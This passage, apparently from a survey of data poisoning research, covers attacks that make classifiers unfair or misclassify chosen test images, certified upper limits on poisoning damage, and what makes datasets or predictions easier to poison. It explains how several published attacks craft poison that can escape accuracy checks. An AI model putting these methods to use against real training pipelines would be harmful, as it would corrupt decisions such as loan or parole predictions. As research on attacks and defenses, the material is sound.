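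They also prove that this can be hard to avoid. Suppose there are two classes, and the first model gives the correct label an average probability of 0.95 on its easiest group. If the attacker flips labels in that group, the wrong labels get an average probability of 0.05. Under the theorem's assumptions, the labels in every clean group get a higher average probability, so a method that gives extra weight to high-loss examples will usually favor the poison first. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues present this as proof that loss can't separate poison from minorities, but it only rules out giving extra weight by loss. If poison has the highest loss, a filter that removes only the very highest losses would catch it before reaching the minorities.

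Real filters can still remove minority examples along with poison. On the bird photographs, a defense called EPIc, which drops examples with unusual gradients, removed most of the poison and most of the minority examples. Accuracy on the worst-off group was 55.3%, compared with 59.1% when the researchers protected minority examples from removal. Combining such a filter with a method that helps minority groups didn't solve the problem, because a strict filter removed too many minority examples for the method to work and a lenient one left poison that the method amplified.

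Jagielski and colleagues suggest checking accuracy group by group on a diverse, carefully labeled validation set. This requires the developer to know which groups to check and who belongs to them. Kulkarni and colleagues point out that medical image collections often lack this information, while an attacker can train a model to infer a patient's demographics from the images. A developer could look for groups by clustering, as the attacker does, but small groups have few test examples on which to measure accuracy. When Jagielski and colleagues divided their data into 400 clusters, some had no test examples.

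## Attacks that make a model unfair

A fairness attack widens the difference in how a model treats two groups. Unlike an attack on a subpopulation, which raises the error rate on one group, it can do this without raising the error rate on either. Most fairness attacks are objective-driven, meaning the attacker searches directly for poison that widens the difference, but in at least one the attacker chooses a target model first.

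### Measuring the gap

Suppose a model approves or rejects loan applications from two groups, $s=1$ and $s=0$. Write $\hat y=1$ if the model approves an applicant and $y=1$ if the applicant would repay.

Demographic parity requires the same approval rate in both groups. The gap is

$$\big|P(\hat y=1\mid s=1)-P(\hat y=1\mid s=0)\big|.$$

Equalized odds compares like with like. It requires equal approval rates among the people who would repay, and also among those who would not. The gap is the larger of the two differences:

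$$\max_{y\in\{0,1\}}\big|P(\hat y=1\mid y,\,s=1)-P(\hat y=1\mid y,\,s=0)\big|.$$

Equal opportunity is a weaker version of equalized odds that applies only to people who would repay. A model can be fair by one measure and unfair by another. If 60% of one group and 30% of the other would repay, a model that predicts repayment perfectly has no equalized odds gap but a demographic parity gap of 0.3.

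Now take 100 applicants from each group, half of whom would repay.

| Group and model | Approved, would repay | Approved, would default | Approval rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either group, clean model | 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 50% | 80% |
| Group 1, poisoned model | 50 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 70% | 80% |
| Group 0, poisoned model | 30 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 30% | 80% |

Both gaps rise from 0 to 0.4 because all of the poisoned model's mistakes in group 1 are now undeserved approvals, and all of its mistakes in group 0 are undeserved rejections. Accuracy stays at 80% in each group, so a developer who checks accuracy group by group, as Jagielski and colleagues suggest, would not notice the change.

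### Widening the gap directly

*Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness* (Solans, Biggio and Castillo, 2020) adapts the classic gradient attack on support vector machines. The attacker gives validation examples made-up labels that assign the favorable outcome to everyone in the disadvantaged group and the unfavorable outcome to everyone else. The attacker then moves the poison points to maximize the model's loss on these labels, which pushes the model to reject the first group and approve the second. The attack has no target model, and its objective does not protect accuracy.

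Solans and colleagues attacked logistic regression and linear support vector machines on 2,000 synthetic points and on COMPAS, a dataset of 6,167 offenders in Florida labeled by whether they were arrested again within two years. As the poison increased, the fairness gaps widened and accuracy fell more modestly. They plot these results without listing the figures. An ordinary attack on accuracy affected fairness much less. When the attacker had to craft the poison against a substitute model, the results became erratic above about 20% poison.

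Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues (2020), in *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks*, proposed two attacks, neither with a target model. Their influence attack maximizes the ordinary loss plus a multiple of

$$\frac1N\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)\,d_\theta(x_i),$$

the covariance between group membership and the signed distance $d_\theta(x_i)$ from the decision boundary. The multiplier sets how much the attacker cares about unfairness compared with errors. Their anchoring attack needs no gradients. The attacker picks someone in the advantaged group with an unfavorable label and adds points next to them with the same group and a favorable label. In the disadvantaged group, the attacker does the reverse.

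They tested both attacks on models trained with the hinge loss, using COMPAS and two other datasets, at poison ratios up to 1. In their plots, the influence attack widens the gaps most.

In *Adversarial Bias*, Chan and Tong (2025) give figures for the anchoring attack and compare it with their own. Their attack aims for a model that predicts the favorable outcome for everyone in one group and nobody in the other, which gives the largest possible gap, 1, on both measures. This goal specifies the model's behavior but not its parameters. The attacker trains a substitute model, finds people whose predictions don't yet follow the rule, adds copies of them with labels that do, and repeats. Chan and Tong prove that with unlimited poison a related strategy succeeds against naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats features as independent within each class.

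The table shows changes on COMPAS at a poison ratio of 1, with groups defined by gender. The anchoring attack produced 100 candidate poison sets, and the attacker could choose the one that kept accuracy highest or the one that widened the gaps most.

| Victim | Attack | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Anchoring, chosen for accuracy | −0.3 points | +0.155 | +0.336 |
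| Logistic regression | Anchoring, chosen for unfairness | −13.4 points | +0.608 | +0.665 |
| Logistic regression | Chan and Tong | −28.1 points | +0.768 | +0.770 |
| Decision tree | Anchoring, chosen for unfairness | −1.7 points | −0.057 | −0.036 |
| Decision tree | Chan and Tong | −30.6 points | +0.775 | +0.775 |

The attack in the first row is the stealthy kind described in the loan example, but it needs as much poisoned data as clean data. Chan and Tong's attack is much stronger and also works on decision trees, but it lowers accuracy by 28 points, which few developers would overlook.

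### Why fairness constraints can help the attacker

A developer can train with a fairness constraint, which means choosing the model with the lowest loss among those whose gap on the training data is at most a limit $\delta$. Chang, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) found in *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning* that this constraint can make a model easier to poison. Their attack, also objective-driven, adds the points that score highest on a weighted sum of the loss and the equalized odds gap, mainly to reduce accuracy.

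They attacked logistic regression on COMPAS, with race as the group and a poison ratio of 0.1. In the version below, the attacker can only choose which existing records to add and can't change their labels. The figures are equalized odds gaps on test data.

| Victim | No attack | Attack on loss alone | Attack on loss and gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.21 | 0.26 | Not tested |
| Constraint, $\delta=0.1$ | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
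| Constraint, $\delta=0.01$ | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Constraint, $\delta=0$ | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.53 |

Under attack, the models with the strictest constraints became less fair than the model with none, and lost more accuracy. At a ratio of 0.2, the constrained models did little better than a model that always gives the same answer.

These results may overstate the danger in practice. Chang and colleagues removed hard-to-classify records from the clean and test data and put them in the pool the attacker chose from. The attacker therefore added real records, but some were of a kind missing from the clean data.

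Most of the effective poison was in the smallest subgroup, Black defendants with the rarer label. An unconstrained learner can ignore a few odd records in a small subgroup, but a constrained learner has to match that subgroup's rates in the rest of the population.

In a small example, there are 900 majority and 100 minority applicants. Half of each group would repay, and the features perfectly separate those who would repay from those who would default. The attacker adds 40 minority records that look like defaulters but are labeled "repaid", a ratio of 0.04 to the original records. The learner knows each applicant's group and may approve a random share of similar applicants.

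Without a fairness constraint, the learner ignores the poison because 50 defaulters in the clean data look the same. The clean model approves only 50 of the 90 minority applicants labeled as repaying (56%) but all such majority applicants, which violates equalized odds on the poisoned data. Approving the minority applicants who look like the poison would raise the minority's rate, but it would also approve the minority defaulters, so the learner would have to approve majority defaulters at the same rate. The learner makes the fewest training errors by rejecting 200 of the 450 majority applicants who would repay. The gap in approval rates among applicants labeled as repaying is then zero on the poisoned data and 0.44 on clean data.

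| Constraint | Learner's response | Accuracy on clean data |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ignores the poison | 100% |
| Demographic parity | Approves 22% of minority defaulters | 98.9% |
| Equal opportunity | Approves all minority applicants | 95% |
| Equalized odds | Rejects 44% of majority applicants who would repay | 80% |

Chang and colleagues likewise found that the majority group lost the most accuracy when the victim model had a fairness constraint, and the minority group lost the most when the model had none.

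### How general the problem is

*Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data* (Konstantinov and Lampert, 2021) proves that an adversary who can rewrite a random fraction $\alpha$ of the training data can, on some problems, make any learner return an unfair model, however much data there is. In some cases the model is still as accurate as possible, so measuring its accuracy doesn't reveal the unfairness. The extra unfairness that no learner can avoid is inversely proportional to the rarer group's share of the data.

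Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues (2023), in *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise*, give a formula that shows why small groups matter. In a group that makes up a share $r$ of the population, corruption can shift a fixed model's apparent approval rate by at most

$$\frac{\alpha}{(1-\alpha)\,r+\alpha}.$$

With $\alpha=0.03$, that is about 6 percentage points for a group that makes up half the population and 38 points for one that makes up 5%.

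Their paper is also a reply to Konstantinov and Lampert, whose results imply that a constrained learner can lose a large amount of accuracy even when $\alpha$ is small. That holds if the learner must pick from a fixed set of classifiers. Blum and colleagues let it ignore its classifier for a random share of people and decide by a weighted coin flip instead. The worst-case loss of accuracy then depends on the constraint:

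- For demographic parity it is proportional to $\alpha$, as it is without any constraint.
- For equal opportunity it is proportional to $\sqrt\alpha$, and no learner can do better.
- For equalized odds it can still be large however small $\alpha$ is.

This answers the objection about accuracy more than the one about fairness. The learner only has to appear fair on the corrupted data, so its fairness gap on clean data can still be large, especially if one group is small.

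*Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) also weakens the idea that fairness and robustness always conflict. When an adversary corrupts labels at a rate $\eta$, a deterministic classifier can guarantee an error of $2\eta$ at best, and randomizing cuts this to $\eta$. Learning with this smaller error is equivalent to achieving multiaccuracy, a fairness requirement that predictions be right on average within each of many groups. Multiaccuracy doesn't require error rates to match across groups, the requirement that attackers exploit under equalized odds.

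### Using an unfair model as the target

A model-targeted attacker could choose the target as in a subpopulation attack, but require a minimum gap between groups instead of a minimum error rate on one group. The attacker could then use the greedy attack or Gradient Canceling to aim for that model, and could estimate in advance how much poison it would need. An extreme target predicts the outcome from gender alone, and is wrong 49.2% of the time on the COMPAS records that Chan and Tong used. Logistic regression without a penalty returns this model with 73% confidence in each prediction only if labels agree with the gender rule about 2.72 times as often as they contradict it. Of every 1,000 clean records, 508 agree and 492 don't, so the attacker has to add at least 829 that agree. A less confident version of the target makes the same decisions and requires fewer added records, but the poison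 must also cancel the influence of every other feature, which this count leaves out.

In *Breaking Fair Binary Classification with Optimal Flipping Attacks*, Jo, Sohn and Lee (2022) carried out a model-targeted attack on fairness. Their victim trains under an equal opportunity constraint and doesn't use group membership to make predictions. The target is the model that the victim would have chosen without the constraint. It already has the lowest error, so the attacker only has to make it look fair by changing the recorded group of some people. These changes don't affect any model's error, so the victim chooses the target once it meets the constraint.

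Suppose that 100 people in each group deserve approval, and the target approves 60 of them in group 0 and 90 in group 1. The attacker takes 20 of the 40 rejected people in group 0 and records them as group 1. Now the target appears to approve 60 of 80 in group 0 and 90 of 120 in group 1, which is 75% of each. In general, let $P$ and $Q$ be the numbers of deserving people whom the target rejects and approves in group 0, and $R$ and $S$ the same for group 1. The attacker needs

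$$\frac{|PS-QR|}{\max(P+R,\;Q+S)}$$

changes, here $3{,}000/150=20$. Jo and colleagues prove that no attack that changes only labels and recorded groups can do it with fewer, provided the target is the only model with the lowest error. For other targets, their attack first changes labels until the target has the lowest error, which can take more changes than necessary. If the target is already the most accurate of the perfectly fair models, for example, the attacker doesn't need to change anything.

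They tested the attack on synthetic data, changing 3.2% of the records. Their target was a logistic regression model with 88% accuracy and a gap of 0.19. (They measure the gap between one group's approval rate and the overall rate, so it is smaller than the gap between the groups.)

| Victim | Accuracy | Gap | Gap after random group changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fairness constraint | 79% → 85% | 0.05 → 0.14 | 0.06 |
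| Err-Tol, designed for corrupted data | 81% → 88% | 0.06 → 0.19 | 0.18 |
| FR-Train, which uses a clean validation set | 79% → 82% | 0.03 → 0.08 | 0.04 |

Accuracy rose in all three cases because the victim had given up accuracy for fairness, and the attack reversed that trade. Err-Tol did worst because it loosens its fairness constraint to allow for corrupted data, so the target model can satisfy it. Random changes harmed Err-Tol almost as much, so careful targeting added little. The attack can't make a model less fair than one trained without a fairness constraint unless the attacker also changes labels.

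Attacks meant to reduce a model's accuracy can also make it less fair. Van, Du and colleagues (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks on Fair Machine Learning*, ran the KKT attack against a classifier with a fairness constraint on the COMPAS dataset. Accuracy fell from 95.0% to 89.0%, and the equalized odds gap rose from 0.108 to 0.136. One of their own objective-driven attacks, aimed only at unfairness, widened the gap to 0.195 and left accuracy higher, at 90.8%.

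A developer who checks for unfairness on the poisoned training data can't detect the group-changing attack, because the target looks fair there. To detect it, the developer needs separate records with the correct groups. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) describes a way to estimate a finished model's gap by querying it. On a linear COMPAS model, the average error of the estimate rose only from 0.019 to 0.021 when an adversary tampered with the queries to hide the unfairness.

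## Why some datasets and some predictions are harder to poison

With 3% poison and no filter, the best known attacks raise a linear support vector machine's error from 2.9% to 34.8% on the Enron emails, but only from 1.2% to 3.6% on images of the digits 1 and 7. Either the digits are naturally hard to poison, or nobody has found the right attack yet. Testing more attacks can't settle this, because the next one might succeed, but proving a low enough upper limit on the damage could.

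### An upper limit on the damage

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, calculate such a limit for a victim who discards outliers and trains on the rest. Let $F$ be the set of points that pass the filter, and pick any fixed model $\theta$. Training returns the model with the lowest total loss, so the victim's model fits the mixture of clean and poisoned data at least as well as $\theta$ does. Losses are never negative, so its loss on the clean data alone can't exceed its loss on the mixture. Whatever the attacker adds, the victim's average clean loss is therefore at most

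$$U(\theta)=\frac1n L(\theta;D_c)+\varepsilon\max_{(x,y)\in F}\ell(\theta;x,y).$$

The limit on the damage from poisoning is low if some model fits the clean data well and also has a low loss on the worst point the filter lets through. Under the hinge loss, every misclassified point has a loss of at least 1, so $U(\theta)$ also limits the error rate. For example, if a model has a clean loss of 0.03 and a worst-case loss of 1.5, 3% poison can't raise the error rate above 0.03 + 0.03 × 1.5 = 0.075, or 7.5%.

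To find a good $\theta$, Steinhardt and colleagues repeatedly look for the worst allowed point and adjust the model to fit it better. These points also form an attack. For a convex loss and a fixed filter, the loss this attack causes on the mixture approaches the limit as the dataset grows, so the limit on that loss is nearly tight.

The limit applies to the test error only if the training and test losses are close and the filter does not remove clean points that matter to the model. Calculating the limit also requires the clean data, so Steinhardt and colleagues recommend using it to compare defenses during design, not to guarantee that a deployed system is safe.

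"Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks" first tests an idealized filter that knows the true center of each class and removes points too far from it. With a poison ratio of 0.3, the certified error was at most 7% on the MNIST digits and 10% on Dogfish, and no attempted attack raised the error above 4%. On the IMDB film reviews, an attack with a ratio of only 0.03 raised the error from 12% to 23% despite a filter of the same kind. The paper attributes this to IMDB's many irrelevant word features, which give the attacker more room without moving the classes further apart.

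A real filter has to estimate the class centers from data that may already contain poison. The digits were still safe at poisoning ratios up to 0.05. But at 0.3, the attack shifted the estimated centers so far that the filter accepted very harmful points, and the error rose to 40% on the digits and 22% on Dogfish.

None of these limits holds for neural networks, because an attacker might steer training into a bad local minimum. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) instead bounds the region of parameters that gradient training could reach under any attack of a given size. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) turns such bounds into limits on indiscriminate, targeted and backdoor attacks. The resulting limits are valid but can be far above the true worst case. Sosnin and colleagues' exact method avoids this looseness, but so far only on very small problems.

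### Separation, spread and room for poison

In their 2023 paper on robust distributions, Suya and colleagues ask which properties of a dataset explain the difference between Enron and the digits. They give each example a score, $w^\top x$, where $w$ is the clean model's weight vector, and measure three things:

- Separation (Sep) is the distance between the average scores of the two classes.
- Spread (SD) is the standard deviation of the scores within the classes.
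- Size is the gap between the highest and lowest scores that any allowed point can have.

Doubling the weights doubles Sep, SD and Size without changing any prediction, so only the ratios Sep/SD and Sep/Size are comparable across datasets. A robust dataset should have high values for both ratios.

Their main theorem gives the exact effect of the best possible attack in a simple case with one feature, $x$. The two classes are equally common and follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation. Allowed values of $x$ run from $-u$ to $u$. The victim uses the hinge loss and predicts the sign of $wx+b$, where $w$ can only be 1 or $-1$.

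The best attack puts all its poison at the two ends of the allowed range, with the wrong labels. Suppose the class averages are at equal distances on either side of zero. If the attacker splits the poison evenly, the correct classifier has a loss of $1+u$ on every poison point, while the reversed classifier, with $w=-1$, has none. The attack therefore reverses the classifier once

$$\varepsilon\,(1+u)\;\ge\;\text{average clean loss if reversed}-\text{average clean loss if correct}.$$

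If $u$ is too small for that, the attacker can only shift the boundary. The theorem gives these values for 3% poison:

| Class averages | Standard deviation | Clean error | Error after shifting the boundary | Smallest $u$ that allows reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $-1$ and 1 | 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 53 |
| $-3$ and 3 | 1 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 132 |
| $-3$ and 3 | 3 | 15.9% | 16.0% | 121 |

The poison has almost no effect unless it reverses the classifier. An attacker needs far more room to reverse it when the classes are well separated, and slightly less when they are spread out. The change is so abrupt partly because the weight has only two possible values. A real classifier can also shrink or rotate its weights, a case Suya and colleagues leave to future work.

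For other distributions, they prove only an upper limit. With the hinge loss, the error after the best possible attack is at most

$$\text{clean loss of the clean model}+\varepsilon\,(1+\text{Size}).$$

This is Steinhardt and colleagues' argument with the clean model as the fixed $\theta$. Good separation and low spread keep the first term small. At 3% poison, the second term alone exceeds 100% once Size passes about 32, so the limit no longer rules anything out.

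### Seven datasets compared

Suya and colleagues ran the influence, KKT, min–max and greedy attacks on undefended linear support vector machines and kept the most damaging result for each dataset. "Filtered Enron" is Enron without the 3% of emails closest to the clean decision boundary.

| Dataset | Clean error | Increase at 3% poison | Sep/SD | Sep/Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1–7 | 1.2% | 2.4 points | 6.25 | 0.23 |
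| MNIST 6–9 | 0.3% | 2.7 points | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult | 21.5% | 3.2 points | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST 4–9 | 4.3% | 6.6 points | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8% | 7.9 points | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron | 2.9% | 31.9 points | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Filtered Enron | 0.2% | 33.1 points | 1.18 | 0.01 |

The four attacks mostly did similar damage to any one dataset, so the choice of attack explains little of the variation. Clean error does not predict the damage either. Filtered Enron has the lowest clean error and the largest increase in error, while Adult has the highest clean error and one of the smallest increases. The two ratios predict the damage much better, since the three most robust datasets have the highest values of both and the two versions of Enron have the lowest.

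Adult fits this pattern only because Suya and colleagues calculated the ratios from test points that the clean model classifies correctly. On all the test data, Adult's Sep/SD is 1.45, close to Enron's 1.15. They argue for leaving out misclassified points because those can't become new errors. That is reasonable, but the evidence is weaker when one of only seven datasets fits the pattern because of this choice.

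The Dogfish figure is also uncertain. The attacker knew the test set, which is small, and the poison overfitted to it. At a ratio of 0.03, the error was 31.8% on the test images and 6.5% on the training images.

Comparing datasets shows only a correlation, so Suya and colleagues also ran an experiment within one dataset, MNIST 1–7. They let the poison's pixel values exceed the normal maximum of 1, which leaves the clean data and Sep/SD unchanged.

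| Highest poison pixel value | Sep/Size | Increase in error at 3% poison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 2.4 points |
| 2 | 0.12 | 3.6 points |
| 5 | 0.05 | 7.8 points |
| 10 | 0.02 | 15.6 points |

This is good evidence that room for poison causes vulnerability, at least on this dataset. The evidence for separation is less clear. Replacing images far from the boundary with copies of images near it lowered Sep/SD from 6.25 to 4.55 and raised the damage from 2.4 to 8.1 points, but it also lowered Sep/Size.

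Limiting where an attacker can place poisoned points isn't always enough to protect a dataset. In tests, filtering out points far from their class centers raised Sep/Size to 0.11 on Enron and 0.12 on Dogfish. With the filter, attacks added 4.3 percentage points of error on Dogfish but still added 25.6 on Enron. The filter didn't change Sep/SD, which was 5.14 for Dogfish and 1.18 for Enron.

A developer may improve separation by using better features. Suya and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell trucks from ships, using features from image networks of varying quality. Features from better networks gave higher Sep/SD and Sep/Size ratios and less damage from poisoning, and each ratio had a correlation of $-0.98$ with the damage. When the networks were trained without images of trucks or ships, the correlations were weaker, at $-0.66$ for Sep/SD and $-0.90$ for Sep/Size.

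The theorems cover every possible attack, but the comparison across datasets is based on only the four attacks that Suya and colleagues ran. They also calculated approximate upper limits on the error an attack could cause on two undefended datasets at 3% poison. On MNIST 1–7, the worst possible error is between the 3.6% that attacks have achieved and 20.1%. On Dogfish, it is between 8.7% and 34.9%. They suspect the true values are well below the upper limits, because the hinge loss overstates the error rate.

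Still, at least some of the known attacks are not optimal. Several did less damage on Enron as the poison ratio rose, but under mild conditions the damage from an optimal attack would never decrease as the ratio rises.

### Single predictions

A dataset that resists attacks on overall accuracy can still contain vulnerable predictions. On the Adult dataset, 3% poison barely changes the overall error, but a smaller amount made a model misclassify most of one low-income group.

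Under the Lethal Dose Conjecture, test points that are harder to learn are easier to poison. As Suya and colleagues describe it, if the most data-efficient learner needs $n$ clean examples to classify a point correctly, then the best defense on $N$ training examples can tolerate a number of changes proportional to $N/n$. With 50,000 training examples and $n=1{,}000$, that is on the order of 50 changes. However, $n$ is usually unknown.

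Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) prove in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* how much error is unavoidable when an attacker sees the test point and may alter a fraction $\eta$ of the training data. On the worst data distributions, even the best learner's error exceeds that of the best available classifier by about $\sqrt{d\eta}$, up to logarithmic factors, where $d$ (the VC dimension) measures how flexible the learner's set of classifiers is. The learner must make random choices to achieve this, since earlier work showed that an attacker can push any deterministic learner's error close to 100%.

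These are worst cases, and real test points vary a great deal in how easy they are to attack. In *Not All Samples Are Equal* (also titled *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*), Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) tried to predict this difficulty without running any attacks. For each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, they tried to make the model predict each of the nine wrong labels, with eight training runs per label. The attacker used gradient matching and added faint noise to 1% of the training images without changing their labels. An attack succeeded only if the model gave the test image the chosen wrong label.

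Xu and colleagues propose three predictors. One of them, ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA), is the share of correct predictions for an image throughout clean training. They trained 100 models for 40 epochs each, so each image's EPA averages 4,000 predictions. An image that models learn early and never forget has an EPA near 1 and should be hard to poison.

EPA doesn't depend on which wrong label the attacker wants, but the poisoning distance does. Let $g$ be the gradient, at the clean model, of the loss on the test image with the wrong label $y_p$. The poisoning distance is the smallest single step along $-g$ that produces this label:

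$$\delta=\min\{\eta>0:\ \text{the model }\theta_c-\eta\,g\text{ labels the image }y_p\}.$$

A binary search finds $\delta$ for all nine wrong labels in about 1.3 seconds, using only the model's weights. Despite its name, $\delta$ is a step size. The weights move a distance of $\delta\,\|g\|$, so two images with the same $\delta$ can require quite different changes to the model. Equally large changes can also have different values of $\delta$. In a linear logistic model, suppose one image has a feature vector of length 1 and a margin of 1, and another has a length of 2 and a margin of 2. Flipping either prediction moves the weights by 1, but $\delta$ is 1.37 for the first image and 0.57 for the second.

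The third predictor adapts the reachability threshold of Lu and colleagues. Xu and colleagues treat the shifted weights, $\theta_p=\theta_c-\delta g$, as the target model and calculate its threshold, $\tau$, from the clean data's gradient. They call the result a lower bound on the poison budget, but like any $\tau$ it applies only to one exact set of weights. Their average $\tau$ values range from 0.0004 to 0.0034, well below the 0.01 (1%) the attacker used. Many attacks still failed, so $\tau$ can at best rank attacks by difficulty.

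### How well the predictors work

EPA separates images that are easy to poison from those that are hard fairly well. One car image with an EPA of 0.999 got the wrong label in 22% of attacks, another with an EPA of 0.68 in 90%, and a third with an EPA of 0.03 in 99%. The last result is weak evidence about poisoning, because clean models also got that image wrong nearly every time.

Xu and colleagues avoided this problem in a test that retrained only each model's last layer, because they used only images that every clean model ended up classifying correctly. Both attacks in this test give poison images internal features that resemble those of the test image.

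| Attack | Success on low-EPA images | Success on high-EPA images |
|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 28.4% | 1.2% |
| Bullseye polytope | 94.7% | 49.8% |

The finished model's confidence is a poor substitute for EPA. Attacks meant to make the model classify airplanes as birds succeeded 47% of the time on images with an average EPA of 0.996, and 91% of the time on images with an EPA of 0.925, even though the clean model was slightly more confident about the second group. A developer who looks only at the final model would miss this difference, but calculating EPA the way Xu and colleagues did takes 100 training runs.

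The evidence for $\delta$ and $\tau$ is weaker. For each of the ten classes, Xu and colleagues compared the wrong label that was hardest to produce with the one that was easiest. Each predictor was higher for the harder label in eight classes, compared with about five expected by chance. The differences were usually small compared with the variation between images. For airplanes, $\delta$ averaged 0.119 for the hardest label and 0.105 for the easiest, with standard deviations of 0.042 and 0.030. Xu and colleagues suggest that cats and dogs are exceptions because attacks on them nearly always succeed, but this doesn't explain why both predictors were wrong for horses, where success rates differed clearly, at 69% for the harder label and 87% for the easier one. Among images with similar EPA, however, $\delta$ and $\tau$ ranked attacks better than EPA did.

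Adding more poison helps little when the test image is hard to attack. On the ten images with the highest EPA, raising the share of poisoned training images from 1% to 5% increased the attack's success rate only from 64% to 73%. On the ten with the lowest EPA, poisoning 0.1% of the training images was enough for a 70% success rate.

All of these results come from small images in ten classes. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, a first test with eight images supported EPA, but Xu and colleagues acknowledge that EPA is much less predictive there. They suspect that with so many similar classes, a model's predictions change too erratically during clean training to show which images are vulnerable.
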